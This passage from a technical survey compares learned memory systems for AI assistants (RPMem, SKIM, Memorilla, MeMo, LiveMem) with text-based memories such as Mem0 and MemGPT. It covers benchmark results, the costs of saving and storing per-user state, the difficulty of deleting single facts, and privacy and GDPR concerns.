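Companies replace their models often, and most of the memories described so far would be lost each time, because a memory bank, an attention cache, a cartridge or the matrix in Metis works with only one model. RPMem avoids this problem by using a separate model, ModernBERT, to read the sessions. When the model that answers the user changes, the memory $h_t$ stays the same, and only the decoder has to be trained to produce a LoRA for the new model.

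Zhao and colleagues reused the compressor they had trained with Qwen3-8B and trained new decoders for four other models. With a new gate for each model, the average PERMA score was 89.6%, compared with 76.0% when they also trained a compressor from scratch. Both versions had one pass through the training data for the new model, but the reused compressor had already had five passes with Qwen3-8B. Training a decoder for the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 took 31 hours on eight graphics processors. A company would train one decoder for each new model, and that decoder would serve all its users.

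They also tested switching models partway through a user's history. The system stored the first half of the sessions using one model, then changed the model and its decoder and stored the rest with the old gate. The table shows the results on one PERMA setting.

| Switch | Old gate kept (%) | Gate trained for the new model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B | 85.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | 76.0 | 86.0 |

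The memory still worked after the switch, but keeping the old gate lowered the results by 6 to 10 points. In the second case, the result was below the roughly 80% that Qwen3-4B averages on this type of question with the full history in its context. A builder who still has training examples could retrain the gate in minutes.

Charakorn and colleagues had already used a larger Gemma model that handles both images and text to produce LoRAs for a text-only Gemma. With this setup, the score on short passages fell from 81.4% to 70.5% of the full-text score. But the text-only model could then name the object in a picture 75.0% of the time, choosing from ten options, although the hypernetwork had trained only on text. Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MeMo*, go further and keep the memory in a separate model, so a builder can replace the answering model without access to its weights.

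### Solving for the weight change directly

RPMem needs hundreds of GPU-hours of training before it can store anything. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization* (Piao, Ryu and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this training by calculating the weight change with a formula. The method, SKIM, changes one matrix in one layer.

The matrix $W$ is the last one in a layer's feed-forward step. It receives a vector $k$ and returns $Wk$, so it can work like a lookup table, with $k$ as the address and $Wk$ as the content. To store a fact, SKIM needs an address that a later question will reach and a content vector that makes the model say the answer. It gets both from the user's message in four steps:

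1. The model lists short phrases that state specific facts. From a message about yoga classes, it might take "Serenity Yoga".
2. The model writes questions that each phrase answers, such as "Which studio do I practice at?". The software scores each question and keeps those that point clearly to this phrase and not to another one in the same message. It also adds reworded versions.
3. The model reads each question, and the software records the vector that enters $W$ just before the answer. This vector is the key $k_j$.
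4. A short gradient search finds a vector $d_j$ that makes the model answer with the phrase when the software adds it to the layer's output. The weights don't change during this search.

With the keys as columns of $K$ and the content vectors as columns of $D$, SKIM looks for a change $\Delta W$ that returns each $d_j$ for its $k_j$ while staying small:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \lVert \Delta W K - D\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

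The exact solution, which needs no training, is

$$\Delta W = D\,(K^\top K + \lambda I)^{-1}K^\top$$

With a single stored fact, the changed matrix returns $d$ multiplied by $\lVert k\rVert^2/(\lVert k\rVert^2+\lambda)$. For example, if $\lVert k\rVert^2$ is 180 and $\lambda$ is 20, it returns 90% of $d$. A larger $\lambda$ weakens the memory but disturbs the model less.

Each time new messages arrive, SKIM discards the old $\Delta W$ and solves again from the original weights with all the pairs so far. The result is the same as if all the messages had arrived at once, so later facts don't gradually weaken earlier ones as they do in a fading memory bank. But the order of the messages also has no effect, which is a problem when facts change. Suppose the question "What is my hobby?" produces the same key for "reading" in March and "hiking" in June. When $\lambda$ is small, the solution returns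 the average of the two content vectors. To return only the newer one, the system would have to find and remove the old pair first.

### What SKIM recalled

Piao and colleagues tested SKIM on LongMemEval questions about something the user had said in one earlier message. They excluded questions with numeric answers, which left 33 facts, and stored up to 32 of these in each of five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The models then received only the question.

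With all 32 facts stored, the models recalled 63.1% of them on average, from 46.9% for Mistral to 75.0% for Qwen3. Without any memory, they answered 3.1% to 15.6% correctly. When Piao and colleagues gave the model the correct answers to store but still had it write its own questions, recall was about 91%, so most of the loss comes from choosing the wrong phrase to store rather than from storing it.

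Their analysis of the 59 failures is consistent with this. In 22 cases the model never listed the right phrase, in 22 it preferred another phrase from the same message, and in 15 it reached the right content but produced a garbled answer. No question led the model to a different stored fact. The models recalled 81.1% of proper nouns but only 36.9% of descriptive phrases like "a lighter shade of gray".

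The test was easier than a real conversation in at least two ways. Piao and colleagues stored only the messages that contained an answer, so the models never had to pick them out from hundreds of ordinary ones. LongMemEval also gives each question its own chat history, so the 32 facts come from 32 separate histories and are less alike than facts about one person would be. Questions about a user's dentist, doctor and optician would produce similar keys, so the models might mix up those facts, which never happened in this test.

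The test also doesn't show how many facts the matrix can hold. Recall was close to 100% with four facts and fell steadily as the number grew. The facts may have been crowding each other out, but those added last were also more often descriptions, which are harder to recall at any position. Storing the same facts in a different order would separate the two explanations.

### The data that SKIM keeps outside the model

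Piao and colleagues present SKIM as a memory with no external storage. The model needs none to answer a question, but solving again after each new message requires keeping all the past keys and content vectors. In Llama-3 8B, one pair has 14,336 + 4,096 = 18,432 numbers, or about 74 KB at 32 bits. A single fact can need several pairs, while the sentence it came from takes perhaps 100 bytes. The calculation also takes longer as the pairs accumulate, although one of the method's stated requirements is a constant amount of computation per message.

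A different form of the same solution avoids the growing store:

$$\Delta W = \Big(\sum_j d_jk_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_j k_jk_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

The two sums stay the same size as new pairs are added to them. For Llama-3 8B they contain 264 million numbers, the same as 14,336 separate pairs, so they save space only when the memory holds more pairs than that. *Larimar* (2024) uses a related method for an earlier type of memory. It updates a memory matrix together with a matrix that summarises the keys, so the result remains the best fit to everything stored so far.

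### Is the model still frozen?

RPMem and SKIM change the weights the model answers with, but both can leave the original weights untouched. RPMem computes $W + \gamma BA$. SKIM's formula has the same form, since setting $B = D(K^\top K + \lambda I)^{-1}$ and $A = K^\top$ gives $\Delta W = BA$, a LoRA whose rank is at most the number of stored pairs. Software can keep $B$ and $A$ in a separate file and add their effect while the model runs. Such a model is frozen under the definition used so far, which requires only that the original weights receive no updates.

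The answer changes if the software writes the sum back into $W$, as Piao and colleagues do when they install the edit. The model then has a new matrix, and restoring the old one exactly requires a saved copy, because subtracting $\Delta W$ leaves small rounding errors. A company that serves many people from one copy of a model would also have to keep each user's changes separate, because one user's sessions would otherwise affect everyone's answers.

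Even a separate weight change alters how the model handles every input. Jeong's cross-attention design has a strength setting that can turn off the memory read, but $\Delta W$ acts on every token in every question. Its effect on unrelated text is small only if the vectors for that text point in different directions from the stored keys. RPMem's loss of 3.8 points on instruction following measures this effect. Piao and colleagues require SKIM to leave general behavior unchanged, but they evaluate only recall.

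Keeping the original weights makes it easy to remove everything a user has stored, but removing a single session from a merged memory is much harder.

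## When does a learned memory do better than stored text?

Most commercial assistants store memories as text, which requires no training. A learned memory has to lead to better answers than stored text to justify its training. Several research groups have tested both with the same answering model, and which works better depends heavily on the kind of question.

### How text memory works

A text memory extracts facts from a conversation, stores them, searches them when a question arrives and pastes the results into the context. The system in *Mem0* (2025) is a typical example. If a user writes "I like reading", a language model writes a note such as "The user likes reading". The software then finds the five stored notes closest in meaning, and the model chooses whether to add the new note, update or delete an old one, or do nothing. According to *ThinkFlow* (2026), the model makes this choice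 through tool calls, which are requests that the software carries out. If the user later writes "I've given up reading for hiking", the model can rewrite the old note without changing the others.

To search, an embedding model turns each note $d$ and the question $q$ into vectors $e(d)$ and $e(q)$, and the software picks the notes with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \frac{e(q)\cdot e(d)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(d)\rVert}$$

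The score is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts are about the same thing.

The system in *MemGPT* (2023) leaves more of the work to the answering model. Its design is based on how operating systems move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. The context window holds fixed instructions, a small block of notes and a queue of recent messages. The model calls functions to edit the notes and to search everything else, which is stored outside the window. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the main weakness of this design is that it is hard to decide what to move in and out of the window. Bringing in the wrong text wastes space, and archiving too much causes "memory blindness", in which the model has no indication that a stored fact exists.

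Every step in both systems is an exchange of text, so a builder can connect them to a commercial model without seeing its weights, and the notes still work when the model changes. The notes also shorten the input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Mem0 achieved a 26% relative improvement over OpenAI's memory on LoCoMo, with token costs more than 90% lower than pasting in the full conversation.

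A note-taking model can miss evidence because it decides what to write down before it knows the question. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) joined LongMemEval sessions to make longer, more mixed conversations. As the sessions grew, Mem0 wrote fewer notes, its accuracy fell, and its notes partly or completely left out much of the evidence needed to answer the questions. Writing notes also takes a lot of reading. For a history of 100,000 tokens, the models behind four such systems read 2 to 21 times that many tokens.

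Threader, a text-memory system, keeps the original messages. A small classifier decides whether each new message continues the current topic or starts another, and the software searches the resulting segments by meaning and by shared words. A second model then reorders the best candidates. Threader beat the strongest of seven other systems by 3% to 7% on two benchmarks. A text memory can keep everything and select only when the question arrives, so it avoids the problem of a fixed-size state, which must always discard information in advance.

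### Reading the whole store for each question

Memorilla, which a team from Stanford and other universities released in October 2026, is a learned memory that also selects what to use when a question arrives. A frozen embedding model converts each document, such as one chat session, into a single vector of 2,560 numbers. These vectors form a table $Z$ with one row per document, so saving a new session only adds a row.

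When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector. A trained module has 16 slots, each with its own learned starting vector, and adds information from the question to all of them, which gives $Q_c$. The slots then attend to every row of the table. Leaving out the normalisation and feed-forward steps, one round of this is

$$R = Q_c + \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(Q_cW_Q)(ZW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)ZW_V$$

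After two rounds, a final matrix turns the slots into 16 memory tokens, which the system places before the question in the input to a frozen Qwen3-8B. The module has 194 million trained weights, far more than any of Jeong's adapters.

A user might mention iron-deficiency anaemia and, months later, ask which foods would give them more energy. The question and the old remark share no words, so a search may rank the remark low. Memorilla's slots can learn to give such a session weight for a question about food and to ignore it for a question about train times. In the team's example, the model with Memorilla recommended iron-rich foods, while the version with text search gave general advice about carbohydrates.

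Selecting at question time improved results in a comparison on PersonaMem-v2 with a smaller Qwen model. Memorilla scored 44.0%, while a variant that read the same documents without seeing the question scored 34.7%.

Memorilla still compresses each document when it stores it, because every embedding has the same length. A document in the FactKG benchmark is one fact of about 13 tokens, which should fit easily. A PersonaMem-v2 session has about 280 tokens, so exact names are more likely to be lost. The attention formula also doesn't account for the order in which documents were stored. If a user's favourite hobby changes from reading to hiking, the module can't determine which statement is newer unless the text of the sessions shows it.

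### Eight benchmarks

The Memorilla team trained the module on 2 million Wikipedia passages, then on 1.3 million examples of question answering and summarising, and finally on the training questions of the eight test benchmarks. They compared it with several other methods, all of which use the same frozen Qwen3-8B to answer:

| Benchmark | No documents | Top 50 passages | All documents | Best other method | Memorilla |
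|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 30.9 (xRAG) | 44.6 |
| PersonalizationV4 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 59.1 | 67.9 (MemoRAG) | 66.7 |
| FactKG, checking claims | 66.0 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 (all documents) | 84.3 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 36.0 | 55.6 | 52.6 | 56.6 (MemoRAG) | 57.0 |
| NarrativeQA, books | 10.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 20.5 (MemoRAG) | 19.3 |
| PubMedQA, medical abstracts | 21.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 (LLMLingua-2) | 59.0 |
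| LaMP-4, headlines in a user's style | 12.2 | 15.1 | 14.2 | 16.1 (xRAG) | 18.2 |
| LaMP-7, tweets in a user's style | 43.1 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 46.8 (xRAG) | 48.4 |

The NarrativeQA row and the two LaMP rows show ROUGE-L, which measures the length of the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with the reference. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers. xRAG turns one retrieved passage into a single memory token. MemoRAG has a second model read the whole collection and write search terms. LLMLingua-2 deletes the less important words from the text.

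Memorilla has the highest average, 49.7 compared with 47.5 for MemoRAG, but nearly all of that lead comes from PersonaMem-v2. Without that benchmark, the averages are 50.4 and 50.2. The TriviaQA lead is two questions out of 500. On PubMedQA, the model has only 324 tokens to read, so compressing them saves almost nothing and loses detail.

The result also depends on the type of question. On NarrativeQA, Memorilla did better than the top 50 passages by 4.9 points on "why" questions and 7.0 on "how" questions. The passages did better by 3.5 points on "who" questions and 2.9 on "which" questions, where the answer is usually a name in the text. On FactKG, accuracy with 50 retrieved facts fell from 78.7% for claims that rest on one fact to 51.8% for claims that combine four, while Memorilla stayed above 80%. But most FactKG claims come with more than 50 facts, so the search sometimes missed one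 that the claim needed.

The team also counted the questions that only one of the two methods got right. On FactKG, only Memorilla was right on 15.9% of claims, and only retrieval was right on 10.0%. On PersonaMem-v2, the shares were 27.1% and 9.2%. The team suggests combining the methods, since at least one of them was right on 94.3% of FactKG claims and 53.8% of PersonaMem-v2 questions.

Those totals overstate what a combination could achieve, because some of the right answers are lucky guesses. Retrieval scored 26.7% on PersonaMem-v2, where guessing scores about 25%. Memorilla got 55.4% of the questions wrong, and guessing on those would get about 14% of the whole test right. The 9.2% that retrieval got right and Memorilla got wrong is therefore no evidence that retrieval contributed anything.

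### How much of Memorilla's lead comes from training?

Memorilla trained on each benchmark's training questions, but the Qwen3-8B that read the full text did not train on them. A version of Memorilla with a smaller Qwen model scored 82.6% on FactKG, and it still scored 76.6% when the team replaced every document vector with random noise. The untrained Qwen3-8B scores 66.0% without documents, so training probably contributes more to the FactKG score than the stored facts do.

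The variant that never sees the question also learned to do well on FactKG while ignoring the documents. It scored 78.7%, about the same as Qwen3-8B with 50 retrieved facts, and replacing its documents with noise made no difference. Memorilla's 3.9-point lead over the full text is smaller than this training effect, so it doesn't show that 16 memory tokens carry more than the text itself.

In the other test, the team trained a LoRA on the same examples without any documents. Memorilla scored higher on all eight benchmarks, but on PubMedQA and LaMP-7 the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also favours Memorilla because it used the 8-billion-weight model, while the LoRA used a 4-billion-weight one. The gain on LaMP-7 therefore probably comes more from learning what the benchmark's tweets generally look like than from learning one user's style.

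The PersonaMem-v2 result is more convincing. xRAG was trained on the same benchmark and reached only 30.9%, so familiarity with the expected answers can't easily explain a score of 44.6%. The test users were also different from those in training. Still, the scoring may help a trained system. The model writes a free answer, which counts as correct if its embedding is closer to the correct option than to any of the others. A system that has learned to write in the style of the options is easier to match.

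### Speed

Answering from one stored document took about 0.75 seconds with either Memorilla or the full text. With 512 documents, or 128,000 tokens, it still took 0.74 seconds with Memorilla but 19.9 seconds with the full text. Memorilla's memory module takes 2 milliseconds, and generating the answer takes almost all of its remaining time. Encoding the 512 documents took 2.6 seconds, but the system does this only once.

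Text search is the more relevant comparison because it also avoids reading everything, but the team did not time it. If the delay grows in proportion to the text, five passages of 250 tokens would add about 0.2 seconds. The stored vectors are compact only compared with an attention cache. For a user with 200 sessions, the vectors take 1 MB and the cache takes 6.9 GiB, but the original text would take about 0.2 MB.

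### A memory model that answers in words

The other learned memories in this comparison need access to the answering model's inner layers, or at least to its input vectors. MeMo, by Quek and colleagues, does not. It stores documents in the weights of a separate, smaller model, and the answering model sends that model questions in plain language and receives its replies. The answering model can therefore be a commercial one such as Google's Gemini.

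To build the memory, a model with 32 billion weights first turns the documents into questions and answers. It extracts facts, merges related ones, and rewrites questions that make no sense without the source. It also writes questions that describe a person or thing and ask for the name, and questions that connect several documents. The questions connecting documents matter most. When Quek and colleagues left them out, accuracy on book questions fell from 24.0% to 6.4%, although these questions also made up almost all of the training data. A model with 14 billion weights then learns to answer the questions without seeing the documents.

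When a user asks a question, the main model splits it into smaller ones for the memory model. It uses the replies to identify the person or thing the question is about, asks for more facts about it, and combines them into an answer. This can take up to 16 rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for MeMo, a search by embeddings, and HippoRAG2, which searches a network of linked facts.

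| Method | Web research, Qwen | Web research, Gemini | Books, Qwen | Books, Gemini | Linked Wikipedia facts, Qwen | Linked Wikipedia facts, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.0 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 26.6 | 17.0 | 41.8 |
| Embedding search | 50.7 | 57.0 | 20.6 | 26.6 | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| HippoRAG2 | 56.1 | 66.3 | 21.4 | 23.2 | 42.2 | 57.0 |
| MeMo, one round | 32.6 | – | 24.8 | – | 37.6 | – |
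| MeMo, all rounds | 54.2 | 66.7 | 26.9 | 53.6 | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| Only the right documents | 79.7 | 88.3 | 51.4 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 73.0 |

MeMo's largest lead over the search methods is on books with Gemini, where searching didn't help. Gemini scored 26.6% without any documents, the same as with embedding search and higher than with HippoRAG2. The main model would do even better than with MeMo if it read the right documents itself.

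The number of rounds explains part of MeMo's advantage. With one round, MeMo did worse than HippoRAG2 on two of the three benchmarks. The search methods seem to have searched only once, and a model that could keep searching, as MemGPT's can, might also improve with more rounds. Quek and colleagues report results from the training epoch that scored best on the test questions, which favours MeMo.

Irrelevant documents reduced MeMo's accuracy less than HippoRAG2's. When Quek and colleagues added one irrelevant document for every relevant one in the web-research test, HippoRAG2's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 56.1%, while MeMo's stayed at about 54%. But HippoRAG2 was more accurate both with and without the added documents.

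MeMo suits a fixed collection of documents better than a personal history. Preparing the questions for ten books took about 200 GPU-hours, and training took another 150. To add new documents with less computation, Quek and colleagues trained a second memory model and merged its weights with the first. This took a third less computation, but accuracy on the book questions fell from 26.9% to 15.8% with Qwen. HippoRAG2 scored 21.4% with Qwen, so the researchers' claim that the merged model still beats every search method is true only with Gemini. In an interview with VentureBeat, they recommended ordinary retrieval when the answer is in one document or the documents change quickly, and MeMo when an answer combines information from many places.

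### Where each kind leads

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test on conversations, comparing LiveMem with other systems under a limited window. Their retrieval system used a small embedding model with 0.6 billion weights.

| Benchmark | Recent text only | Retrieval | LiveMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, long chat histories | 22.4 | 54.8 | 30.2 |
| LoCoMo, long conversations | 25.5 | 40.5 | 31.4 |
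| EventQA, events in books | 44.5 | 61.2 | 50.6 |
| ∞Bench-QA, long books | 11.7 | 22.8 | 25.1 |
| NarrativeQA, books and scripts | 31.3 | 23.3 | 37.1 |
| FactConsolidation, facts that change | 17.7 | 9.0 | 17.5 |

Retrieval clearly does better than learned memory when the answer is a particular remark and the question resembles it, as in most of LongMemEval and LoCoMo. Even a simple search scored nearly twice as high as LiveMem on LongMemEval. Neither method handles changed facts well. A search ranks the old and new versions of a fact almost equally because both resemble the question.

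Learned memory most clearly outperforms stored text on implied preferences. On PersonaMem-v2, Memorilla and RPMem both beat the same Qwen3-8B given the user's full history. But on PrefEval, LightMem's text notes beat RPMem when only 10 or 70 turns separated the preference from the question.

Learned memory also does well when an answer combines many sources, but the evidence is weaker. Memorilla's lead on FactKG may come from training, and MeMo's lead on linked facts depends on asking several rounds of questions. The results on books are mixed. MeMo beat retrieval, LiveMem beat retrieval on two of three benchmarks, and MemoRAG beat Memorilla.

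### How strong were the text systems?

These comparisons mostly used simple text systems. The Memorilla team ranked passages by cosine similarity alone, without the word matching and reordering that Threader adds. They used a 4-billion-weight model to write Mem0's notes, and those notes worked poorly on some benchmarks. On PubMedQA, Mem0 passed on an average of only 8 tokens from 324-token abstracts and scored 24%, barely above the model's 21% without any documents.

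Newer text systems also try to fix the weakness of stored text that Memorilla exploits. *T-Mem* (2026) tests a text memory on LoCoMo-Plus, where a question shares no wording with the remark that answers it, and the two are connected only by the story or by cause and effect. The learned memories discussed here have not been tested against T-Mem.

Published scores for current text memories are hard to compare with those for learned ones because the answering models differ. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) compares ten text systems on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B. *AtomMem* (2026) reruns its competitors with GPT-4o-mini, which T-Mem also uses on LoCoMo. Cai and colleagues use GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano in their main tests, while LiveMem and Memorilla run on Qwen models with 4 or 8 billion weights.

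The choice of answering model can matter more than the choice of memory. In tests by Quek and colleagues, HippoRAG2 with Qwen scored 42.2% on linked facts. Replacing Qwen with Gemini raised the score to 57.0%, while keeping Qwen and replacing HippoRAG2 with MeMo raised it only to 48.3%. This favours text memory, which can work with the strongest commercial models.

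## What has to be saved, corrected and deleted between sessions?

A text memory needs little work when a session ends, because its notes are already in a database that any later model can read. A learned state is in the working memory of the machine that runs the model, so the system has to save it before the session closes and reload it, for the right user and with the right adapter, before the next session begins.

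### Ending one session and starting the next

In Jeong's design, the system saves the bank $P$ when a session closes and loads it when the next one opens. Before saving, it has to apply the write rule to the session's last turn. A new user gets the bank's starting values.

LiveMem keeps each request's state in its own slot. Its software frees the slot when the reply is complete, so a builder would have to copy the state to disk just before then. The copy must also include each branch's last three inputs, which Liu and colleagues keep in the same slot, because the branch mixes every token's input with the three before it. The branch writes to its state at every token, so it needs no final write.

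RPMem writes to memory only once per session, so the system has to decide when a session is over. If a user leaves a chat open for a week, nothing from it enters memory until the system closes the session, and the system has to keep the text until then.

If a user chats on a phone and a laptop at once, both sessions load the same saved state and update their own copies, and the copy saved last overwrites the other. A text store can keep both sets of notes, but a system with a single state has to hold back the text of one session and write it into the state after the other session has finished.

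A reset returns the state to its starting values, which removes everything it held about the user. It does not always restore the plain model, as Jeong's tests with an empty bank showed. RPMem's decoder adds a fixed block to every LoRA, so even a memory of zeros changes the weights. To restore the plain model, the system also has to unload the adapter or the LoRA.

Liu and colleagues treat a reset as separate from the forgetting that the branch learns. If a user types "Forget what I said about reading", the erase gate may respond correctly, but this isn't guaranteed. A "delete my memory" button therefore has to overwrite the state directly in software.

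### One state per user

A memory bank does not record who said what, so each person needs their own. If someone who likes reading shared a bank with someone who likes football, its rows would mix the two, and the question "What do I like?" could retrieve either. Liu and colleagues also keep training examples separate. They pack several into one sequence of 64,000 tokens and reset the state to zeros at each boundary, so that no example can influence the next.

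On a server that handles many users at once, a bug could save one person's state in another person's slot. The only symptom would be odd answers, whereas an engineer could spot misplaced text notes by reading the model's input. A builder can guard against the mix-up by storing the user's identifier with the state and checking it before loading.

### Why a state needs its own adapter

According to Jeong, the read parameters learn to decode whatever structure the write rule leaves in the bank. The write matrices are random, so that structure depends on the seed used to generate them. If a builder trains a new adapter from a different seed, the same sentence produces a stored vector in an unrelated direction. In 2,048 dimensions, the similarity between the old and new vectors would typically be within about 0.02 of zero, where 1 means identical. The new read parameters could not decode the old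 bank.

The adapter file has to include the write matrices, even though training never changes them. A builder could omit them by accident, because software that saves only the trained parameters would leave them out and might draw new ones at the next start. For Flan-T5-XL, the three matrices of the shared write rule have 12.6 million numbers, or about 50 MB.

Every saved state needs a label with the model and adapter versions. After retraining the adapter, the builder has to keep the old version running for existing users or rebuild their states from text. RPMem and Memorilla are more flexible because a separate model does the encoding, so the stored data can remain usable after the answering model is replaced. *Memorilla* points out that its vectors are the same ones an ordinary search index would use, so a single file could serve both memory and search. Both systems still depend on the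 encoder that produced the vectors.

### How much each system stores

Jeong's larger bank for Flan-T5-XL has 640 rows of 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, that makes

$$640 \times 2{,}048 \times 4 = 5{,}242{,}880 \ \text{bytes} \approx 5 \ \text{MB}$$

The table gives the same calculation for the other systems, with four bytes per number except where it says 16 bits.

| System | Stored for one user | Growth with history | What the stored data depends on | How to remove one fact |
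|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong's bank, 640 rows | 5.2 MB | None | Model and adapter | Rebuild from text |
| Jeong's Hebbian matrix, 810 by 810 | 2.6 MB | None | Model and adapter | Rebuild from text |
| δ-mem, one state per layer | 9 KB | None | Model and adapter | Rebuild from text |
| LiveMem | 75 MB | None | Model and adapter | Rebuild from text |
| RPMem | 0.6 MB | None | Encoder, compressor and gate | Merge the remaining sessions again |
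| SKIM, Llama-3 8B | 74 KB per pair | With every stored pair | Model | Drop its pairs and solve again |
| Memorilla | 5 KB per session (16 bits) | With every session | Embedding model | Delete or re-encode one row |
| Attention cache, Qwen3-8B | 147 KB per token (16 bits) | With every token | Model and all earlier text | Recompute everything after it |
| Plain text | 4 to 5 bytes per token | With every token | Nothing | Delete the words |

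A fixed-size memory saves less space than it seems to. A user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day produces about 49 MB of text in a year, so LiveMem's state is larger than a year and a half of their conversations. The text outgrows RPMem's memory after about five days.

### Deleting one remark from a memory bank

Suppose the user says "I have diabetes" at turn $s$ and later asks the system to delete the remark. The shared write rule, $P_t = \gamma P_{t-1} + A_t^\top V_t$, uses the weights $A_t$ to divide the message's content $V_t$ among the rows of the memory bank. By turn $T$, the remark's own contribution has shrunk to $\gamma^{T-s}A_s^\top V_s$. The system could recompute and subtract it if it still had the text and the bank from before turn $s$.

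This does not undo everything, because the write rule calculates $A_t$ by comparing each message with the bank as it stood. After turn $s$, the bank contained the remark, so every later message was divided among the rows slightly differently. Let $A'_t$ be the weights that the rule would have produced if the remark had added nothing. The bank then differs from a clean one, $P'_T$, by

$$P_T - P'_T = \gamma^{T-s}A_s^\top V_s + \sum_{t=s+1}^{T}\gamma^{T-t}(A_t - A'_t)^\top V_t$$

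The subtraction removes only the first term.

Subtracting a remark's contribution from the bank does not undo its effect on how later messages were stored. For example, suppose a bank has two rows of one number each and starts at (1, 0), ignoring decay for simplicity. The remark has the value 2. The softmax gives 88% of it to the first row and 12% to the second, so the bank becomes (2.76, 0.24). A later message has the value 1. The first row is now fuller and receives 93% of it, so the bank becomes (3.69, 0.31). Subtracting the remark's contribution leaves (1.93, 0.07). Without the remark, the first row would have received only 73% of the later message, and the bank would be (1.73, 0.27).

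What remains here is a later message in the wrong proportions, which would be hard to trace back to diabetes. The problem is worse in a decoder-only model, which reads the bank while it processes each message, so the hidden states it writes afterwards, and therefore $V_t$, can contain the deleted fact itself.

The other fixed-size states have similar dependencies, because δ-mem, LiveMem and RPMem all use the existing state to compute each update. The Hebbian matrix comes closest to allowing a deleted remark to be subtracted exactly, because what is written to the matrix doesn't depend on what it already contains. But the update rule shrinks the matrix whenever it grows too large, and the deleted remark affected how often it shrank and by how much.

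The reliable way to delete a fact is to reset the state and replay the remaining text through the write rule, which requires having kept the text. The replay also has to leave out every passage that repeats the fact. If the assistant answered "Since you have diabetes, try the lentil soup", replaying that answer would store the fact again, even with the user's own remark removed.

Replaying a year of this user's text means reading about 11 million tokens. Shkolnikov estimates that data-centre hardware reads 4,000 tokens in 0.4 seconds, so one deletion request would take at least 18 minutes. A system can shorten this by saving a copy of the state after every session. To delete a remark from session 40, it loads the copy from session 39 and replays only what follows, leaving out the remark. It must also destroy every copy made from session 40 onward, because they all contain the remark. With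 one session a day, a year of LiveMem copies would take about 28 GB per user.

Deleting a session could take less computation in RPMem. Its compressor turns each session into a fixed-size table without using the memory, and Zhao and colleagues note that these tables can be computed in advance to speed up training. A system could also keep the tables during use, at 0.6 MB per session. To delete session 40, it would drop that session's table and rerun only the gate over the others. The resulting memory would be the same as if session 40 had never happened.

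### Stores that can drop an entry

Memorilla encodes each document separately, so deleting a document's row leaves no trace of it in the other rows. If the remark about diabetes came in a long session about recipes, the system can cut the remark from the text and encode the session again. This, too, requires the text to have been saved. Otherwise, removing the remark means deleting the whole session's row.

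The formula in SKIM suggests that a fact could be deleted just as cleanly, although Piao and colleagues do not discuss deletion. The method recomputes the weight change from the original weights each time, so leaving out a fact's pairs gives the change that the remaining pairs alone would have produced. The system needs to record which pairs came from which message, because one fact can have several pairs.

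Deleting one remark's keys and values from an attention cache does not remove all traces of the remark, because the model computed the entries for later tokens with the remark in context. Only a whole session's cache can be deleted without leaving traces elsewhere, and only if each session's cache was computed independently.

### Can someone read a saved state?

A saved attention cache reveals the original text almost word for word. In Qwen3-8B, each value in the first layer depends only on its own token, because the model applies position only to queries and keys and has not yet mixed in other tokens. Anyone with the published weights can compute the value for every token in the vocabulary and match each cached value to its token.

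A single vector for a whole session holds much less, but it can still reveal the content. In its first training stage, Memorilla learns to make the frozen model paraphrase a Wikipedia passage from the passage's stored vectors. Someone who stole a user's vectors could train the same kind of module to paraphrase their content.

How much a stored vector reveals about its input depends on how its model was trained. Badger (2026) found in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that a language model's own embeddings typically contain relatively little information about the input, however much data and computing power went into training. Embeddings from models trained to regenerate their input kept almost all of that information. Improving a memory's recall of exact details probably makes its stored vectors more revealing too.

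Someone who steals a saved state may not need to decode it. If they also have the matching adapter and an open model, they can load all three and ask "What illnesses do I have?" The answer will often be wrong, since the fixed-size states recall single facts poorly. Broad traits are easier to recover. In RPMem's case study, a recommendation of audiobooks revealed a probable disability, although the memory contained no text.

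Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can require a company to correct inaccurate personal data and, in many circumstances, to erase it. The regulation covers information about an identifiable person in any format, so it almost certainly covers a state saved under a user's account. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The opinion does not cover per-user states, but a working memory is very unlikely to pass that test, because its purpose is to answer questions about the user.

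### Readable text or compact vectors

Jeong writes that deployed systems should let users inspect, edit and delete stored entries. His own bank has no such entries, because each row blends parts of many messages. Lei and colleagues ask for user consent, deletion mechanisms and a filter for sensitive information. In δ-mem, that filter would have to act before the write, because nobody can identify details such as a diagnosis in the 8 by 8 matrix afterwards.

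Text meets these demands much more easily. Cai and colleagues prefer it for conversations because people can read and update it, while memories in weights or internal states are harder to control. Zhao and colleagues, who built a competing kind of memory, agree that people can inspect text and that it suits questions that need precise evidence and a source.

Text notes can also retain traces of deleted information. A model that reads the note "I have diabetes" may write a second note, "Prefers low-sugar recipes", which survives when the user deletes the first. A single note that the model keeps rewriting, as in PersonaMem-v2, depends on its earlier versions as a memory bank does. But the user can at least read the note and delete the line. Threader avoids the problem by keeping the original messages. After a deletion, it needs to recompute only the vectors for the affected segment, which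 it encodes three times, as the user's words, the assistant's words and both together.

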